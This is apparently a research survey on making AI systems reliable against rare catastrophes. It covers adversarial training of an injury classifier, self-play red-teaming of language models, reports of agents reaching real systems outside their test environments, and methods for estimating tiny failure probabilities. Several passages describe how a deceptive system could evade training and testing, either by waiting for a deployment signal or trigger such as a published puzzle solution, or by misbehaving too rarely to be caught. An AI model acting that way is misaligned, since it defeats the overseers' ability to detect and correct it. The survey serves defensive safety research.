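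The researchers trained a first classifier on ordinary examples and then attacked it in three rounds, adding the successful attacks to the training data each time. In the first round, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and people checked whether the paraphrases still described injuries. In the third, contractors edited violent passages with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

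The researchers measured usefulness, ordinary failures and resistance to attack separately:

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Output quality (50% = as good as unfiltered text) | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Estimated injuries per 100,000 filtered outputs (95% interval) | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
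| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Failures became twice as hard to find deliberately, but accidental failures did not become measurably rarer. A single score would have hidden this difference. Both failure rates depend on two missed injuries among 100,033 test passages, so the test could easily have failed to detect a real halving of the rate. Ziegler and colleagues also warn that their intervals are probably too narrow.

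The researchers attribute much of the low failure rate to a very strict threshold. The classifier rejected anything it scored above about 0.2%, including roughly a quarter of harmless passages. The strict threshold barely reduced quality because a story can continue in many ways, so the system could try another sentence. Quality would probably fall more on a task with few good answers.

One researcher judged the remaining failures to be less blatant on average. In the worst of ten successful attacks on the original classifier, a character lost their only hand. In the worst attack on the final classifier, a girl in the afterlife saw her father there, which implies that he had died. But the researchers could still produce more direct injuries when they attacked the classifier themselves with different tactics from the contractors'.

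Ziegler told the interviewer Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were a little disappointing. He said the two safety measures correspond loosely to two strategies a deceptive system could use. It could wait for an obvious sign that it has been deployed, which attacks are meant to imitate, or it could misbehave at random so rarely that training is unlikely to catch it. The quality measure is included because a classifier that rejects everything would pass both safety tests.

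The team later found that its classifiers were too small to fit the adversarial examples in their training data, so the experiment provides little evidence of what a competent learner, in Christiano's sense, would have done with those examples. The team also suspected that part of the gain came from learning to recognise the contractors' habits, which would not help against a different attacker.

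### Training the attacker as well

Ziegler and colleagues tried and failed to train a language model as the attacker, partly because they had no automatic way to tell which of its examples actually described injuries. More recent systems come closer to Christiano's game. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) presents Self-RedTeam, which trains an attacker and a defender against each other. Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of one automated attack method by up to 50.7%.

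The paper also compares self-play with training the defender against an attacker that doesn't learn. Self-play improved safety by a further 17.33%. The resulting model was also more useful, with a win rate of 38.09% on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. Christiano's hope of improving safety without giving up reward therefore seems realistic for this kind of failure.

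B's payoffs in Christiano's game don't reward variety, but an attacker can repeat a successful trick only until the defender learns to block it. This would explain why the attacks in Self-RedTeam stayed varied throughout training and ended up much more diverse than those of an attacker trained alone.

*GPT-Red* (2026) applies self-play on a larger scale. It turns existing tasks for AI agents into environments where an attacker tries to make the agent misbehave. OpenAI has used successive versions of the attacker to train each of its production models since GPT-5.2, and the final version works with goals and target models that were not part of its training. The paper still calls robustness "far from solved". An attack success rate is very different from a catastrophe probability, because it depends on how hard the attacker tries.

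### When training catastrophes do harm

The batch setting does not penalize catastrophes during training. This is reasonable for the story task, because the injuries are fictional. The main burden is labour, since a thousand new attacks at 26 minutes each would take a contractor about 430 hours.

It is much less reasonable for agents that can run programs and use networks. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents in training or evaluation had reached real computer systems outside their intended test environments. These disclosures make the warning in *Online Learning 2* about escapes from simulation hard to dismiss.

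Adversarial training makes such leaks more worrying because it produces catastrophes on purpose. If training involves 10,000 of them and each has a one in 100,000 chance of doing its damage in the real world, the chance of at least one real catastrophe is nearly 10% before anyone deploys the agent. The batch version's two scores would not include this risk. Designers who accept only a small probability of catastrophe in deployment should set a similar limit for training as a whole.

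Developers can reduce the risk by asking an agent what it would do in a hypothetical episode and showing the answer to the oracle. But they then have to predict how the environment would respond, and errors in those predictions carry over into training. A realistic test environment avoids some of these errors but is often harder to isolate.

A successful attacker B is also a hazard because it has been trained to bring about catastrophes, so its developers have to keep it from being stolen or misused.

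### Learning by asking for help

If catastrophes in training aren't free, an agent can try to learn without causing any. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that learns during real use and can consult a mentor, such as a human driver who can take over the car. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The step's payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs over T steps:

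μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

This is the probability of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The agent never sees the payoffs, since in real life one sees whether a crash happened but not how likely it was. (The bandit model in *Online Learning 2* lets the learner observe the risk directly.)

To learn anything about situations in which it didn't ask the mentor, the agent has to assume that similar situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues assume that when the input is x, taking the mentor's action for input x′ instead lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

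In general, if the agent asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps, its worst-case regret provably approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Asking in one section reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked.

Each wrong guess adds very little risk, but the risk accumulates. With L = 1, a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least nine-tenths of the sections never get a question. If the agent guesses wrong half the time in those sections, its average risk per step is only about one in 90,000, but its chance of avoiding a catastrophe for all million steps is about one in 80,000.

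Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking for help both go to zero as T grows, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn when mistakes are recoverable. The algorithm runs a standard learning method and asks for help whenever the input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the action the method now proposes. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each one.

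How long this takes depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. Over T steps, regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions the agent asks grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, after a million steps of a one-dimensional problem, the regret is 0.01 and the agent has asked on 10% of steps. With ten dimensions, the regret is about 0.5 and the agent has asked on 72% of steps. A car's camera image has far more than ten dimensions, so the guarantee would be practical only with a very compact description of the situation.

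Christiano's agent can't ask for help during deployment, so it has to learn everything in advance. Plaut and colleagues doubt that this is possible for very general agents, because they expect such agents to meet new situations whatever their training. Their own agent needs a mentor available throughout, though it asks for help less and less often. The mentor also has to be good at avoiding catastrophes, because the agent learns to avoid them only about as well as the mentor does.

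Their objective also has no separate measure of usefulness, so a mentor who keeps the car parked would be ideal under it. At ICML 2025, Plaut and colleagues listed earning high reward while avoiding catastrophe as a goal for future work.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent without a mentor. At each step, the agent either carries out its task, with a reward that can be arbitrarily negative, or abstains and gets 0. It stays within a trusted region and abstains wherever the evidence already establishes that acting would do harm. The paper proves that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step goes to zero. This is weaker than the result with a mentor, where the total probability of catastrophe approaches the mentor's. It also requires abstaining to be safe, as it is for a delivery robot that can wait at the depot but not for a car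 halfway through overtaking a lorry.

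## Estimating the failure rate before deployment

An agent that can't ask for help or abstain has to be safe from its first day in use, so its designers need to know its catastrophe probability before they release it. They can run the finished agent in a simulator as many times as computing time allows, which designers who have only logged data can't do. But ordinary testing is slow, because establishing an upper bound of one in a million takes about three million episodes without a catastrophe.

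Several methods estimate the rate of rare failures from far fewer episodes, but they offer different kinds of assurance. A *guaranteed bound* holds with a stated probability for any agent. An *unbiased estimate* is right on average over many repetitions, though any single estimate may be far off. A *forecast* is right only if some pattern in the data continues.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

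In 2018, Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated racing car that had to avoid the walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. At the start of each episode, the tester chose the shape of the track for the car or the starting pose for the humanoid. Whether the agent then failed depended partly on chance.

The typical humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester choosing starting conditions at random would have needed more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure, more than the agent's whole training took.

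The researchers wanted a network that predicts the probability of failure from each start, so that they could test the dangerous starts first. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough data to train this network. Earlier versions of the agent had failed much more often, and the training process had recorded those failures. The researchers trained the predictor on these records and also told it, for each one, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent's actions contained.

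The method uses only the ratios between the predicted failure probabilities for different starting points, so the predictions can all be off by the same factor. For example, if the finished agent is 100 times less likely to fail than an earlier version from every starting point, those ratios stay the same.

To find a failure, the tester draws 1,000 random tracks (or 10,000 poses), runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. The search figures below are medians over five agents.

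| Task | Episodes with random starts | Episodes with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure probability, car | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the failure probability, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor shortened the search by a median factor of 198 for the car and 3,100 for the humanoid. Finding a humanoid failure took six minutes instead of three days, not counting the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor. Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starts that had led to failures in training. This method needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the typical humanoid, and it found none for one humanoid because the agent had learned to handle those starts.

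### From finding failures to estimating their probability

Tests that search for failures find them far more often than they would occur in use. The tester corrects for this with importance weights, as in off-policy evaluation. The weight of start x is P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is its probability in use and Q(x) is its probability in the tests. The estimate is then unbiased if Q(x) is above zero for every start from which the agent can fail.

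The choice of Q affects only how much the estimate varies. With f(x) as the true probability of failure from start x, the variance is lowest when

Q(x) is proportional to P(x)·√f(x)

Sampling starts in proportion to the square root of f, rather than f itself, keeps the weights on failures from low-risk starts smaller. Sampling in proportion to f would produce more failures, but if every start carries some risk, the resulting estimate would vary exactly as much as one from random testing. The tester would try low-risk starts so rarely that a failure from one would get an enormous weight.

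Suppose one start in 1,000 has a sharp bend. The car crashes in 1% of episodes with a sharp bend and in one in 100 million of the others, so its overall crash probability is about one in 100,000. If the predictor is right, square-root sampling puts a sharp bend in half the tests and needs about 1/250 as many episodes as random testing for the same precision.

Uesato and colleagues measured smaller reductions in testing for estimating the failure rate than for finding a failure, at 14-fold for the car and 34-fold for the humanoid. They required the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Estimation is harder because the tests have to cover every important kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one.

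They also compared 50 versions of one humanoid from different stages of training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. Using the predictor, the researchers chose a version that was more than three times as reliable. The final version would have been a poor choice, because reliability rose and fell during training. A designer watching only the reward would have missed this, because reward usually climbs fairly steadily.

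### When the finished agent fails in a new way

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to how its weaker versions failed. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

Suppose that late in training the car starts to rely on shadows to judge distance. It now also crashes 1% of the time when the sun is low, which happens in another 1 in 1,000 starts. The weaker versions had no trouble with low sun, so the predictor's estimate of the crash risk in those starts is still one in 100 million. The true overall crash probability has doubled to two in 100,000.

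In 10,000 tests, the tester sees about 50 crashes on sharp bends. Each has a weight of 0.002, which gives an estimate of one in 100,000. A crash in low sun occurs only once in about 200,000 of these tests, half as often as in random testing. About 95% of the time, the tester sees no low-sun crashes and reports half the true probability, and the 50 crashes on bends make this figure look precise. The other 5% of the time, the tester sees one low-sun crash, and its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about ten times the true probability. The estimate is unbiased, but no single result is close to the true probability.

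*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem *under-coverage* and points out that it can ruin an estimate even when the tests produce many more failures than before.

Uesato and colleagues offer some reassurance. A predictor trained on weak agents tends to overestimate risk, and the humanoid predictor gave higher predictions for poses unlike any in its data. They also suggest running random tests alongside and using the estimate from those tests if they produce at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it wouldn't help the tester here, since 10,000 random tests have only a 10% chance of including a low-sun crash.

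A better predictor also can't guarantee a bound tighter than the usual 3/n without an assumption about where the failures are, such as the "grain of truth" in the bandit problem. The probabilities in P and Q both add up to 1, so Q can't make every start more common than P does. If all the failures are among starts that Q makes no more common, the tester is no more likely to see one than with random testing. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes a reweighted estimator with finite-sample guarantees, but this limit applies to every estimator.

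The method copes well with distribution shift that changes only how often each starting condition occurs. If sharp bends are ten times as common in a new town, the tester can give the recorded crashes on sharp bends ten times the weight, without running new tests. As with logged data, reweighting can't correct for starting conditions that the tests never included, or for a simulator whose car grips the road better than a real one does.

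### Controlling the whole episode

Uesato and colleagues chose only how an episode began. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, adjust the environment at every step, which suits dangers that develop along the way. Write v(s) for the estimated probability of failure from state s. Their method changes the probability of each event in the environment to

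original probability × v(next state) / v(current state)

where v of a failure state counts as 1. Suppose the car currently has a 1/1000 chance of crashing, and a gust of wind, which has a 1% chance of occurring, would raise that to 5%. The simulator then makes the gust happen 50% of the time.

If v were exactly right, every simulated episode would end in failure, and the weights of its steps would multiply to the true failure probability, so one episode would be enough to estimate it. In practice, the method starts with a poor v and improves it as it runs. It also sets a minimum for the adjusted probabilities so that no weight can become too large.

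In a small grid world where the agent failed about four times in 1,000, the estimate settled after 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for random testing. The method's episodes were longer, so it reduced the number of simulated steps about ninefold rather than 35-fold. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value, but only for problems small enough to store v in a table. For larger problems, they approximate v, and the proof no longer applies. The method also needs a simulator that lets the tester adjust the weather or the other drivers, and the estimate applies only to the original probabilities in that simulator.

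Another approach, *subset simulation*, expresses a tiny probability as the product of several larger ones. Suppose one drive in ten passes within five metres of a pedestrian. The tester continues from those drives, finds that one in ten of them comes within two metres, and repeats the process for smaller distances. Six stages with a probability of one in ten each give an overall probability of one in a million, and at 1,000 simulations per stage they require only 6,000 simulations. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests driving systems, practitioners already use similar techniques, though these work less well when a scenario has many dimensions.

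Subset simulation needs a score for how close each episode came to disaster. Uesato and colleagues rejected such methods because they could observe only whether an agent had failed. *SCARCE* (2026) tries to learn the score from data for language models, where it is hard to judge how close a harmless answer came to being harmful. A learned score doesn't help with failures that have no near misses.

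### Language models that rarely misbehave

A language model can answer the same question differently, so one safe answer is little evidence that the risk is low. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Across 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

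To avoid drawing so many answers, the researchers sample from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Uesato and colleagues made the same correction. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

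The result is an unbiased estimate for one wording of one request. The researchers found that innocuous rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer who tests each question in a single wording could therefore badly misjudge how the model will behave with real users.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A developer also needs to know about queries that nobody has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if no test answer was harmful, this probability distinguishes a query with a one in 1,000 chance of a harmful answer from one with a one in a billion chance.

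The forecast follows the most dangerous queries as the number of queries grows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ψ = A + B·ln n, where one query in n scores at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back into a probability.

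The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the extreme tail takes one of a few standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume it takes the Gumbel shape.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 is therefore forecast to have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, although no test query came close to that.

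Small errors in the inputs can change the forecast substantially. If the one-in-1,000 figure were three times higher, the forecast would be 6%, and if it were three times lower, 0.3%. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the line a little more stable, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast still depends on which queries happen to be in the test set.

The researchers tested the method on queries about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without sampling any answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72% were that close.

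The average error over all combinations was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts missed by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This is a clear improvement, but a valid 95% upper bound would be too low at most 5% of the time. A developer should treat the result as a forecast and leave a wide margin.

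The worst query's elicitation probability also differs from the catastrophe probability, which averages over all queries. Jones and colleagues separately forecast the chance that at least one of n queries gets the harmful answer, and found that this chance can be high even when no single query is particularly dangerous. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

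All these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where the distributions differ, though they note that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. If a new kind of attack appears after release, there is no reason to expect it to lie on the line fitted to the old queries. The researchers suggest updating the forecast during deployment, which would help with gradual changes but would come too late if the first new query caused a catastrophe.

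Angell and colleagues combine the two approaches by using their reweighted estimates for individual queries as the input to an extreme-value forecast. They report accurate predictions of average and worst-case risk on queries they had not tested. This removes some of the work of measuring elicitation probabilities, but the forecast still depends on a representative test set.

### Estimating a catastrophe without finding one

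The reweighting methods have to find failures before they can estimate the probability of failure. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center proposed calculating this probability from the network's internal workings, without using any failing inputs.

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another (the layer's *activations*). The proposal joins the agent and the catastrophe detector into one large network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The researchers describe the whole distribution of inputs and work out, layer by layer, roughly how the activations are distributed, instead of running individual inputs through the network. The distribution at the last layer gives an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

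The simplest version models each layer's activations as a many-dimensional bell curve, which requires tracking only their averages and how they vary together. Another version models the activations as a sum of features that switch on independently. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if an action is extreme in 20 ways at once, and each has an independent 1/100 chance. The probability of a report is then (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by testing.

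This calculation depends heavily on the independence assumption. If all 20 features respond to the same unusual word in the input, they switch on together, and the true probability is one in 100.

The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which approximating a network layer by layer fails. Let h be a complicated function that gives 0 or 1 for each input, as unpredictably as a coin toss. The first layer calculates h(x) and passes it on together with x. The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 1. But h is too complicated for the approximation to capture how the stored result depends on x, so it models the two results as independent coin tosses and gives a probability of 0.5. A correct estimate would have to account for both layers doing the same calculation, which means modelling the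 whole network at once.

If the model of the network includes combinations of activations that no input could produce, it can wrongly predict that the network will fail its internal consistency checks. If it includes only combinations that real inputs produce, it can give a catastrophe a positive probability only by implying that some particular input causes one, and the researchers would again have to search for that input. They suggest using summary properties of the activations instead of a complete distribution, but they only outline this approach.

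They admitted that their methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments. They also accept that accurate estimates are infeasible for arbitrary networks, because the general problem is at least as hard as famous problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. They hope that using whatever information the training process used to produce the network will let them at least detect whether an AI system would sometimes *deliberately* cause a catastrophe.

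### Rare outputs in small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) reported the promised experiments later that year in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used language models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often random input would make a given token (a word or part of a word) the model's top choice. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times, and the researchers obtained the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion runs.

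Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that make the rare token more likely and reweighted the results. The best of their activation-based methods recorded the model's activations on ordinary inputs. It split each record into a part that makes the rare token more likely and a remainder, then combined every such part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent.

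Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the activation method, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still think the activation method is worth pursuing, because it could work where search fails. For example, if a network computes a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse), no search will find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that code's probability.

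Another reason is that training a network to lower an importance-sampling estimate is adversarial training again, since it trains the network on the failures that the search found. Training it to lower an estimate based on activations could also make failures that no search has found less likely.

In the experiments, the input tokens were independent and the "catastrophe" was a single token, which a filter could easily block. Wu and Hilton also adjusted every method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in real use. They use a scoring rule that needs no such adjustment and can handle estimates of exactly zero. Importance sampling often gives such estimates for the rarest tokens because its search finds nothing, while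 the activation method mostly overestimates the probability of rare events.

Parulekar and Liu propose a form of subset simulation that works on activations instead of inputs and uses the distance to the rare output as the missing score. When they weighted overestimates and underestimates equally, their method was more accurate than the older activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as accurate on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. That tendency is useful for catastrophes, but a method that usually overestimates can still underestimate the probability of the one output that matters. The new estimate isn't strictly unbiased either, because it relies on a fitted approximation of the activation distribution.

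### Beating random sampling on random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center with Christiano as a senior author, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) return to the layer-by-layer approach. They extend the bell-curve version by tracking *higher cumulants*, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve, as well as averages and covariances. They tested this on simple networks with random, untrained weights.

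In one test, the final output was 1 if a certain value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average was a small probability. The method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. At those probabilities, that many random samples would nearly always give an estimate of zero. The method outperformed random sampling and three other baselines until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

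For wide enough networks of a fixed depth, the best of these algorithms provably need less computation than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. The proof applies to certain kinds of network and covers the average error over random weights, so it doesn't give a guaranteed bound for any particular network. The method is also weaker on deeper networks. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than random sampling at the widths tested.

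This partly addresses the limitation admitted in 2024, but designers worry about trained networks. Training selects weights for the behavior they produce, and a deceptive system's weights would contain the kind of structure that a method for random weights ignores. Wu and colleagues expect that handling trained networks will require access to the training history, and leave this to future work.

The method also needs a mathematical description of the input distribution, which designers don't have for real traffic or real users. They could instead choose a very wide distribution that gives some probability to anything the agent might meet, as Wu and Hilton suggest for detecting deceptive systems. Extremely small estimates would then be useful for bounding the risk in deployment. If the catastrophe probability under the wide distribution is 10⁻¹², and no input is more than a million times likelier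 in deployment than under that distribution, the catastrophe probability in deployment is at most one in a million.

But a deceptive system could wait for one particular input, such as the solution to a mathematical puzzle that it expects someone to publish. The Alignment Research Center concedes that a wide distribution would not reveal every such system. If the solution has 40 digits, a random 40-digit number matches it with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, and once the solution is in the news, the density ratio could be close to 10⁴⁰. Designers could detect such a system only if they knew as much about its future inputs as it does.
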